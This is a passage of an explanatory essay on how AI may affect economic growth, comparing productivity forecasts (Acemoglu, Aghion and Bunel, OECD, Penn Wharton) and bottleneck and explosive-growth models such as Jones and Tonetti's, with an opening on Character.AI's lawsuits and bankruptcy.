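The most prominent legal dispute over AI companions concerned teenagers. Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, let people talk to invented characters. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. Other families sued too, and in late 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

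Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' private chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December the company said a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. The buyer would receive adult users' data, but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

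The lawsuits are good evidence that the social effects of AI already matter to families, courts and regulators. But we can't learn much from them about how often AI companions cause harm, because they describe a few terrible cases and don't include similar teenagers who never used the service for comparison.

Almost none of this would show up in GDP. The sale doesn't count, because GDP measures new production and the platform already existed. Even if Character.AI had earned $1 billion a year, that would have been about 0.003% of a $30 trillion economy.

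### Does economic change have to come first?

When a technology affects social life through work, economic change comes first or at the same time. The American counties that gained factory workers and lost farmers, for example, had to gain factory jobs. If AI changes family life by changing who earns a living, the shift in earners should be visible in employment and wage figures, even if it isn't visible in total output.

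Communication technology can change social relations without first making the economy more productive, though people do need to be able to afford the device. Villagers in Java went to fewer meetings because a television signal reached them, and a teenager can become attached to a chatbot without any change in the family's income.

Household appliances may have had much of their economic effect through a social change, the movement of women into paid work. In Greenwood and colleagues' model, this movement makes output about a third higher in 1980 than in 1900, even without general progress in industry. Some of the gain is an accounting effect, because GDP includes paid work but not housework. Americans' investment in appliances was only about 0.5% of GDP in 1988, so spending alone would have suggested a much smaller effect.

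## How much growth do cheaper tasks add up to?

Economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity usually start with shares of spending, even though Americans' spending on household appliances was a poor guide to how much appliances changed the economy. They estimate what share of the economy's costs goes to tasks that AI can make cheaper, and how much cheaper it will make them. Even economists who use the same formula forecast anywhere from less than 0.1 to more than 1 percentage point of extra growth a year over the next decade.

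### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small improvement in one part of an economy:

proportional gain in TFP ≈ that part's share of total costs × proportional cost saving

If several tasks get cheaper, their contributions to TFP growth add up: ΔA/A ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + …, where A is TFP, each s is a task's share of costs and each c is the proportional saving on that task. If translation makes up 2% of an economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%.

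The formula leaves out the extra translation people would presumably order once it is cheaper, but for small changes this hardly matters. Before the price fell, firms were already buying the mix of translation and other things that suited them best, so their last dollar of translation was worth about a dollar to them. Shifting the mix a little therefore gains them almost nothing extra.

When a task becomes much cheaper, the savings depend heavily on how easily a business can substitute it for other inputs. Suppose a publisher spends 20% of its budget on translation, and translation becomes 10% cheaper. If every book needs a fixed amount of translation, the publisher's costs per unit of output fall by 2.0%. If the publisher can substitute freely enough that translation stays at a fifth of its budget, they fall by 2.1%. But if translation becomes 99% cheaper, costs fall by 20% under the first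 assumption and 60% under the second.

Hulten also assumed competitive markets, in which prices reflect what things are worth. If AI makes it cheaper for one trader to take profits from another, the formula includes a gain that society doesn't get. A drug that nobody has invented yet has no share of costs, so its weight in the formula is zero.

Even where the theorem holds, a forecaster can overlook some of what will get cheaper. For example, someone who had judged electric motors only by what factories spent on power would have missed most of their benefit.

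### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu of MIT made the best-known forecast of this kind in a 2024 paper, "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page with a calculator, lists his four inputs:

- Tasks that AI could affect make up 20% of GDP.
- Firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years.
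- AI will cut the labour cost of the automated tasks by 27% on average.
- Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of such tasks, so a 27% saving on labour is a saving of about 14% overall.

Multiplying the first two shows that AI would affect only 4.6% of the economy. Multiplying all four gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or a TFP gain of 0.66% after ten years, about 0.07 percentage points a year. In a $30 trillion economy this would be worth roughly $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. That is a lot of money, but nobody would notice it in the growth figures.

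The 23% comes from research on when it would pay a firm to have a computer vision system built to do a task. The 27% is the average result of two early experiments, one on professional writing and the other on customer support.

Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) explains that he separates tasks that are easy for AI to learn, because their answers can be checked objectively, from tasks that require judgement about the context. The early experiments mostly covered the easy tasks. Allowing for this, he put the ten-year gain at less than 0.53%, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How AI is changing work and boosting economic productivity*.

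### The same formula, ten times the answer

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also in 2024, put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula. The last column of this table shows how his 0.66% changes as their inputs replace his, one after another.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after this replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
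| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. In proportional terms, the share of exposed tasks accounts for nearly half of the gap, the share worth automating for a third, the cost saving for about a sixth, and the labour share for very little. So the two forecasts differ mainly over how much work AI will take on, rather than how much it will save on each task.

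A gain of 6.8% in ten years is about 0.7 points a year. The think tank EIG (2026) calculates that if annual productivity growth rose by that much, from 1.5% to 2.2%, GDP per person would be 7% higher after a decade than otherwise. That is substantial but "hardly unprecedented", since productivity grew faster than 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2004.

Aghion and Bunel treat 0.7 as a rough figure. *Ignore the doomsayers*, which they wrote with Xavier Jaravel, gives a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. The bottom of that range is Acemoglu's own estimate, which the three regard as the low end of what the evidence allows. They also made an estimate by assuming that AI would raise productivity about as much as earlier technological revolutions did, which gave 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. This second estimate can't help anyone who doubts that AI belongs with electricity and the computer,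 because it assumes that it does.

### The OECD and Penn Wharton

Other forecasters included more of the economy in their calculations, and their results mostly fall between Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 OECD working paper, estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 to labour productivity growth. The second range is higher because firms buy more equipment and software when they become more productive, which gives each worker more capital.

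The OECD's growth estimates depend heavily on how many firms adopt AI in each country. According to *奇跡か伝説か?*, a summary by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025), Japan's projected adoption rate is lower than those of the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany but higher than those of France and Italy. With high adoption, Japan's gains come fairly close to those of the leading countries. Japan's gains also shrink the most when the calculation includes the difficulty of moving workers between industries and the uneven gains across industries.

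*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, weights each US job by its pay and by the share of its tasks that AI could perform. The lowest-paid jobs are the least exposed, because many of them are manual work or personal services. Exposure generally rises with pay until about the 80th to 90th percentile, which includes programmers and engineers. Making a task cheaper adds more to total growth when well-paid people do it, because the task accounts for a larger share of costs.

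Using a model with conservative assumptions about adoption, Penn Wharton estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3% by 2055, according to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026). That adds about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth for the first ten years and half as much for the next twenty, which is closer to a modest improvement than to a transformation of the economy.

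### What cheaper software could add

AI has probably gone further in software engineering than in any other occupation. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) is about AI's effect on the economy through software engineering alone. Hulten's formula shows why gains in a single occupation, even a well-paid one, can't easily raise economy-wide growth by much.

Suppose software engineers' pay is 1% of GDP. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which managers gave a random subset of 4,867 developers an AI tool that suggested code as they typed. Developers given the tool completed an estimated 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. Completing 26% more tasks in the same time cuts the cost of each by about 21%, which would give TFP a one-time rise of 0.2%. If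 today's agents cut the cost by 90%, TFP would rise by 0.9%, which is more than Acemoglu's total for the whole economy. Even free software engineering would add only 1%, unless people found good uses for far more software than they have now. In that case the gain could be larger, but the economy would still need plenty of things that software can't provide.

The trials also measured completed coding tasks, which is the wrong measure for estimating growth because each task is only one step towards a product that a firm can sell. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for reviews and go to meetings.

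There is now good evidence that this happens. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. They compared firms that had just adopted AI with firms that hadn't yet. Coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but software output rose by less than the gains in coding would suggest. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

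All of these firms used a commercial service that tracks engineers' work, so they may not be typical. But if the pattern is general, a forecaster who applies the saving on writing code to the whole cost of software will overestimate the gain. The right input to Hulten's formula is the saving on software that works and reaches customers, net of the cost of the extra review.

### Do the forecasts freeze AI's abilities?

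The main objection to these calculations, however, is that they underestimate growth. Most of them assume AI's abilities will stay close to what they were in the studies that supplied the inputs, although the forecasts cover a decade in which AI will keep improving.

The two experiments behind Acemoglu's 27% used models no newer than GPT-3.5, and newer models can complete much longer software tasks. The Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) reports the length of task, in human working time, that each model can complete with a 50% success rate: about half a minute for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). By mid-2026 this length was still doubling every several months. If one doubling takes seven months, an hour in February 2025 becomes a full working day by November 2026.

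These are software tasks with a 50% success rate, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that a strong benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model can do the corresponding job. Even so, a forecast to 2034 based on the savings from a 2023 chatbot estimates only the effect of everyone slowly adopting that chatbot.

Hulten's formula also leaves out new products and faster research, because it only adds up savings on things people already do. If AI halved the cost of running a clinical trial, the formula would count the savings on trials but not the value of any extra drugs developed as a result.

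Acemoglu accepts much of this. According to MIT Sloan, he wrote that only two changes would make a considerable difference to his estimates: a larger fraction of tasks affected within ten years, and AI models that are better at making new discoveries, such as new materials or drugs. UNSW BusinessThink reports that he also acknowledges a "huge amount of uncertainty" but maintains that current AI can perform only a small fraction of the tasks in a modern economy. This is a reasonable defence of his estimate as a description of the AI he was looking at, but a much weaker defence of it as a ten-year forecast, which depends on how many tasks AI will be able to perform in 2030 or 2034.

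Aghion and colleagues agree with the critics about research, and call their median of 0.68 a lower bound because it leaves out AI's potential to automate the production of ideas.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the gap between low and high forecasts to similar questions. If the strange gaps in AI's abilities are temporary, the share of exposed tasks will grow. If institutions resist, firms will automate fewer of the tasks they could. But if AI can automate innovation itself, the formula has no input that can be adjusted to account for it.

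### Letting AI improve

Some economists have now built models in which AI's abilities grow. In one, *GATE* (2025), investment buys computing power, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and the extra output pays for more investment.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three possible paths to 2030. The MIT Stone Center has put the paper's inputs into nearly the same form as Acemoglu's. The falls in costs are in logarithms, which suit large changes better, with ordinary percentages in brackets.

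| Scenario | Tasks affected | Share of cases in which AI does the task | Fall in cost | TFP gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (26%) | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (36%) | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (55%) | 13.4% |

The modest scenario comes to 0.12 points a year, not far from Acemoglu's result. The extreme one comes to 2.1 points, thirty times Acemoglu's, although none of its inputs is more than about three times his. Multiplying the inputs together, and by a labour share of 60%, gives results close to the full model's. For the extreme scenario, 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 is 14.4%, compared with 13.4% in the full model. Hulten's approximation therefore seems to hold even for large changes, at least in this model.

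But in the extreme scenario GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030, and an average of 2.1 points a year can't produce that. Presumably most of the gain comes late, and the rest of the growth comes from parts of the model that the four inputs leave out, such as innovation and new capital. Korinek and colleagues offer the scenarios as a way to compare assumptions, so the 15% follows from assuming that AI will do almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and isn't evidence that it will.

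Someone can accept that AI is progressing rapidly without accepting figures like these. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be enormous by recent standards.

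Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from how much companies are investing in AI, rather than from a list of tasks, and work out what growth would be consistent with that investment. They get 5 to 58 percentage points of additional GDP growth in total by 2030. The range is too wide to narrow the question much, and companies can be wrong about what they are buying. But even the low end is several times what Acemoglu expects over a longer period.

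### Which inputs are out of date?

The 27% saving is the most clearly outdated input. Adhikari (2026) compared Acemoglu's inputs with data on how people use Anthropic's models. Both sources suggest that AI reaches tasks that account for 18 to 20% of total wages. But the early experiments found that AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while the usage data imply 9 to 12 times. The experiments lead to an estimate of 0.06 percentage points of added growth a year, and the usage data to 0.7 to 1.2. Adhikari attributes nearly all of that difference to the larger speedups.

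The speed-up probably explains less than that. Working ten times as fast saves 90% of the time, and no saving can exceed 100%. Replacing Acemoglu's 27% saving with 90% in his formula gives 2.2% over ten years, or about 0.2 points a year. Reaching one point a year also requires firms to use AI for nearly all of the exposed tasks instead of 23% of them. The usage data may also overstate how much AI helps, since people tend to give it the tasks where it helps most.

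The 23% reflects both prices and firms' habits, and only the prices are out of date. Acemoglu based it on systems that a firm would have to pay someone to build for a particular job, but firms can now rent a general model by the minute. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), published by the Bank of Canada, estimates that in 2024 and 2025 US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year and quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000% a year. On those figures, buyers got about 21 times as much AI work for 2.4 times the money, so the price of a given amount of work fell by nearly 90% a year. Cost is therefore a much weaker reason not to automate a task than it was in 2024.

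*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms were not using it very intensively, if at all. Firms can take years to automate a task after it becomes worth automating.

There is less reason to reject the 20% figure for exposed tasks, which Adhikari's comparison roughly supports. However, usage data show only what people use AI for now, and the figure should rise as agents take on longer jobs. The figure also limits how much changing the other inputs can raise the estimate. If exposed tasks stay at 20% of GDP, TFP would rise by only 0.20 × 0.535, or 10.7%, even if AI were free and every firm used it for all of those tasks. That is roughly one percentage point a year for a decade.

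A cautious update might keep the 20%, assume firms automate half of those tasks, and raise the saving on labour to 60%. Acemoglu's formula then gives a gain of 3.2% over ten years, or 0.3 points a year. That is almost five times his estimate and a little under half of Aghion and Bunel's. It still excludes any gains from new products or faster research.

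## Can bottlenecks hold growth down when most work is automated?

Hulten's theorem, which adds up savings task by task, works best while AI changes a small part of the economy. But many people who expect transformative AI think it will do most work, perhaps within a decade or two. Economists who doubt that growth would then take off mostly point to bottlenecks. Output depends on many tasks at once, so the tasks AI can't do may limit the total.

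The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. The classic example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, no matter how good its other parts were, because a few rubber seals had become brittle in the cold.

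Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and thinks growth may well speed up. But US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, and none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate. He also warns that weak links could make the harms of AI arrive sooner, because damage to one link can be enough to cause them. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system, long before AI could run an economy.

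### Deriving the ceiling

Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Their numbers have changed between drafts, so the figures here come from Version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, except where noted.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output combines many tasks, and either people or capital (machines and software) perform each one, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below one, so every task is essential.

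Suppose one group of tasks accounts for a share s of all costs and the other group for the remaining 1 − s. If every quantity starts at 1, then

output^((σ−1)/σ) = s × (first group)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × (second group)^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is one half, the exponent is −1 and the formula becomes

1/output = s/(first group) + (1 − s)/(second group)

Average speed works the same way. No matter how fast a driver covers the first half of a trip, the average speed for the whole trip can't be more than double the speed on the second half.

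Now let AI supply unlimited amounts of the first group while the second stays fixed. The term s/(first group) shrinks to zero, so output rises to 1/(1 − s). The same steps work for any σ below one, and give the general ceiling:

output rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

| Tasks that become unlimited | Share of costs (s) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
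| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| Half of everything | 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 |
| All human work | 67% | 1.32 | 1.60 | 3 |
| Nearly everything | 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 |

Jones's favourite example is software. In a May 2026 talk, he said that infinite software would make Americans just 2% richer. That result assumes a σ of 0.5, and at the 0.3 that he and Tonetti use in their March draft, the gain is under 1%. The table's cognitive row covers everything a person could do remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of all labour. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor, Jones's essay as published in summer 2026 includes a similar calculation. In it, AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%, which matches the table at a σ of 0.2.

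The right value of σ is uncertain, and it matters a great deal in the lower rows. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that put the average elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and more recent studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ, because the studies also capture firms moving tasks from people to machines. They also note that the share of business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, businesses would probably have spent a growing share on it. This is good evidence that σ is below one, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.5.

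The ceiling also assumes that nobody changes jobs. Suppose AI took over all cognitive work, and everyone who used to do it moved into the remaining human jobs. If they did those jobs as well as the people already there, the labour available for them would double, and at a σ of 0.3 output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Many accountants would not be good electricians, so the real gain would probably fall between the two.

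### Small gains at 2%, large ones at 90%

While s is small, bottlenecks are a very good reason to expect small gains. Free software alone would explain only a 2% rise in GDP, so anyone who predicts that it will double GDP has to explain the other 98 percentage points.

The same formula gives much larger gains near the bottom of the table. Unlimited amounts of 90% of the economy's tasks make output ten times larger when σ is one half, and still raise it by almost 80% when σ is 0.2.

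Ninety per cent of costs is a demanding condition, since labour receives only about two-thirds of income in Jones and Tonetti's calculation. If AI and robots took over all human work, the 67% row would apply. Spread over ten years, the gains in that row come to between 2.8 and 11.6 percentage points of extra growth a year, depending on σ. Even the smallest would more than double America's usual growth rate. These gains assume that the automated tasks become free, but at a σ of 0.3, making them ten times as productive would deliver nearly all of the gain.

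Spread over fifty years, the same gains add only 0.6 to 2.2 points a year to growth. So bottlenecks alone can't justify a forecast of ordinary growth. The forecaster also has to argue that machines will take over most work slowly or not at all.

Machines can do most tasks while labor still accounts for most of the cost. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines performed 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, when people received 58% of the income for doing the remaining 19%. A prediction that AI will do "90% of tasks" is therefore of little use for forecasting growth without an estimate of what the other 10% will cost.

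### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to examine how much of past growth came from automation. The switch from a person to a machine adds almost nothing in itself, because a firm replaces its bookkeeper with software when the two cost about the same. The firm gains later, because software improves every year, while a bookkeeper's work improves little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

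They then imagine that firms had automated nothing new after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. In that scenario, at least 87% of the growth in TFP between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Better looms don't help much if clerks still type every invoice by hand. Once weaving costs almost nothing, making it even cheaper hardly changes the total cost.

The 87% is a rough figure. No official statistics record which tasks machines performed in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list each industry's tasks and estimate when each was automated. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation happened at half the rate in ChatGPT's data, the estimated advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result almost disappears. The lost growth also depends on the choice of σ. It is 57% when σ is 0.1. When σ is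 0.5 it is 134%, which would mean that productivity fell.

Still, if the result is even roughly right, it should encourage people who expect a lot from AI. It implies that growth came mainly from automating new tasks, and AI may do this faster than any earlier technology.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the general pattern in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in one industry and slowly in another, the fast industry's products become cheap and its share of spending tends to shrink. The slow industry takes up a growing share of the economy and eventually holds back overall growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

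Suppose a country has 100 workers, each of whom can make one unit of goods or provide one unit of care a day. People want equal amounts of both, so 50 work in factories and 50 in care. Then factory workers become ten times as productive. Nine workers can now make all the goods people want, the other 91 provide care, and total output rises by 82%. Another tenfold improvement leaves one person in the factories and raises output by only 9%, and a third raises it by less than 1%.

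Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use this effect to explain how an economy can automate for centuries and still grow at a steady rate. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but growth settles at about 2% a year and capital's share of income at about a third, because the few remaining human tasks are essential and expensive.

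The steady growth depends on automation keeping to that pace, so we can't use the simulation to predict what would happen if AI took over the last tasks all at once.

### Two simulations of the future

In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti model automation that speeds itself up. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks (including research), and the extra output pays for more research. They run this model twice.

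In the first run, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines keep gaining on people at 3.6 points a year. Annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, according to the paper's introduction, although growth seems to reach that rate closer to 2060 in the paper's graph. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth.

In the second run, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income suggests that the model has left something out, but growth would be extraordinary well before then. The run starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice what the model's historical trend implies, so it is better evidence of how long an explosion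 might take (roughly forty years after such a break begins) than of when it would happen.

A single number explains most of the difference between the two runs. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback roughly as follows:

feedback ≈ (yearly improvement in people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ initial growth of GDP

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth eventually explodes if the feedback is above 1. At the historical automation rate of 1.7%, the feedback is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 1. At the computer industry's rate of 4%, it is about 2.

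The historical economy is therefore very close to the threshold. With a more exact value of 0.95, growth in the first run would eventually settle at 19% a year, far above normal. With a value of 0.8, it would settle at 4%. A small error in the inputs could change the long-run forecast greatly, although the slow start is less sensitive.

Both runs assume that machines eventually take over practically everything. If machines never learn to do 3% of tasks, growth speeds up for decades and then falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the first run, nobody could use GDP figures to tell these two futures apart for the next 75 years.

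The projections changed considerably within a few months. In slides from early January 2026, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, compared with 0.3 in the March draft. Their 15 January draft projected incomes 19% above trend by 2060, compared with 13% in March, and found that stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all later TFP growth. Jones's May slides projected that growth in the fast run would reach 13% by 2040, compared with just under 10% in the March draft. In every version, growth accelerates and weak links slow the acceleration, but the dates deserve little weight.

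### When machines can do everything

If machines did all human work, only machines and natural resources could limit output, and an economy can build more machines. This is the basic reason many growth models predict explosive growth once automation is complete.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosive growth. In the first, machines produce all goods, and the growth rate keeps rising without ever becoming infinite. Suppose $100 worth of machines produces $40 of output a year, a fifth of that output goes into new machines, and 5% of the old ones wear out. The stock of machines then grows by $8 − $5 = $3, or 3% a year. If better designs double the output of each machine, the stock grows by 11% a year. If they double it again, it grows by 27%. This doesn't happen while production needs people, because there would be nobody to work with the extra machines.

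In the second kind, machines also do all the research. Better technology then speeds up the search for better technology, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit within twenty years, and output mathematically becomes infinite by then.

When σ is below one, partial automation won't produce either result in these models, because the remaining human tasks eventually limit growth. Explosive growth can begin before automation is complete if σ equals one. The dispute about explosive growth therefore depends partly on whether the last few tasks are essential.

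In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, even if people still do all the research. Automating only research is less certain to speed up growth, because research may have limits that more researchers can't overcome. They also argue that rising wages will eventually make it worth building any machine that could do a job at some price, so full automation doesn't require robots to become cheap.

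Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth from AI, which Besiroglu discussed in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. One of the main arguments is based on increasing returns to scale. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it can produce twice as much with its existing ideas. It also has twice as many people looking for new ideas, so its output should eventually more than double. In the past, countries couldn't invest their extra output in making more adult workers, but they could invest it in AI that can do people's jobs.

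Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that much less automation can produce explosive growth. In their simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches infinite growth within six years. Ideas in one field help other fields, and higher output pays for more research everywhere, which together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. The researchers report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

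The forecasts of six years and forty years both come from models with feedback and bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti base the speed of automation on the past, while Davidson and colleagues base it on recent trends in AI. Neither choice is obviously right, because past technologies took over one kind of task at a time, and the recent trends mostly concern tasks done on a computer.

### Is AI just another machine?

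Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that an economist could have written the January draft's model ten years ago, so it is unlikely to change the mind of anyone who thinks the past few years of AI progress were important news. He suggests several changes that might produce faster growth.

One change to the model is to let researchers aim at the bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task at the same rate. In a real economy, inventors can get rich by removing expensive bottlenecks, so they should concentrate on them. That's a good point, but the incentive already exists: child care has been expensive for a long time, and nobody has invented a machine that does most of it. Directed research would speed up growth a great deal only if AI also made the hard problems easier to solve.

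Coey also wants the model to include "digital workers", which companies could add as quickly as they could pay for them. Jones and Tonetti could reply that their model already includes them, since it counts software that performs a task as capital. But a general-purpose digital worker would take over many tasks at once, including some it wasn't specifically designed to do. If AI becomes that, the historical rate of 2% of remaining tasks a year is a poor guide, and even the computer-industry run may be too slow.

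His third suggestion is to separate ideas about AI from other ideas. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research has to raise output across the economy before it gets more money. AI that improves AI would be a shorter feedback loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports early signs of such a loop and examines how the need for people, computing power or data could break it. Higher output could pay for more chips and data, so these limits may loosen as the economy grows. But chip factories take years to build, and in the meantime AI researchers could run out of computing power to test their ideas.

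Finally, Coey doubts that people and machines compete for whole tasks. Often they do a task together, and a better AI makes the person faster. A nurse with an AI assistant may be able to look after more patients, even if no machine can replace her. The slow human tasks would then improve faster than the 0.5% a year that Jones and Tonetti assume, which sets the growth rate in their most pessimistic case. They chose this figure by judgement, so it is one of the easier numbers to dispute.

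Coey doesn't offer a model of his own and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model". He shows that the slow forecasts depend on AI resembling earlier machines, but he doesn't show that growth will be fast.

### Kindergartens, land and sunlight

Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep some jobs for decades. Their examples include teaching kindergarten, rewiring a building during a renovation, playing professional sport, closing a difficult business deal and sitting up at night with a confused dementia patient.

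A blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these jobs growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. It expects the remaining weak links to be things like energy rather than people. The forecast depends on robots that can do general physical work around the end of this decade. The post's main evidence is how quickly AI has improved at cognitive tasks, which may not carry over to wiring a house. Jones's own comparison is the self-driving car, which still hasn't replaced most drivers more than twenty years after a famous robot race in 2005.

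*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a theoretical paper about physical work, finds that if computing power is limited, people can keep essential jobs merely because automating them costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, people keep those jobs only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price. High costs can therefore delay a growth explosion for a long time, but they can't rule it out.

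Checking AI's work might be another lasting job for people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human verification is the weakest link, and that even if AI does 99% of the work, the last 1% prevents a singularity. The last 1% may prevent infinite growth, but if it is also 1% of costs, output could still rise sevenfold under the ceiling formula at a σ of 0.3, or a hundredfold at 0.5. Verification would have to be a much larger share of costs to keep growth at ordinary rates.

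Natural resources limit growth less than many people expect. Trammell and Korinek accept that a fixed resource with no good substitute would eventually stop growth. But natural resources account for under 5% of income, and sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it. They calculate that with land at 5% of costs, full automation would still raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold. For example, if technical progress of 1% a year now supports growth of 1.5%, it would then support 20%. This long-run calculation leaves out how long people and machines would need to build the mines and power stations, and whether people living nearby would allow them.

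People may also want humans to do some jobs, even when a machine could. Trammell and Korinek mention child care, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. They compare these jobs to horses, which were once central to transport and which people still spend a lot of money on. Spending on horses doesn't hold back transport, because people can drive instead. In the same way, demand for human musicians could keep musicians employed without limiting growth, as long as people are also happy to spend money on things that machines make.

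Human services become a bottleneck only if people insist on them and won't accept more of anything else instead. Some services, such as raising small children, may be like that. But even if people kept 5% of the economy's tasks for themselves forever, machines doing the other 95% could raise output about 3.6 times at a σ of 0.3, before anyone changed jobs. Growth would eventually slow, after everyone had become several times richer.

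## Could life change greatly while GDP growth looks ordinary?

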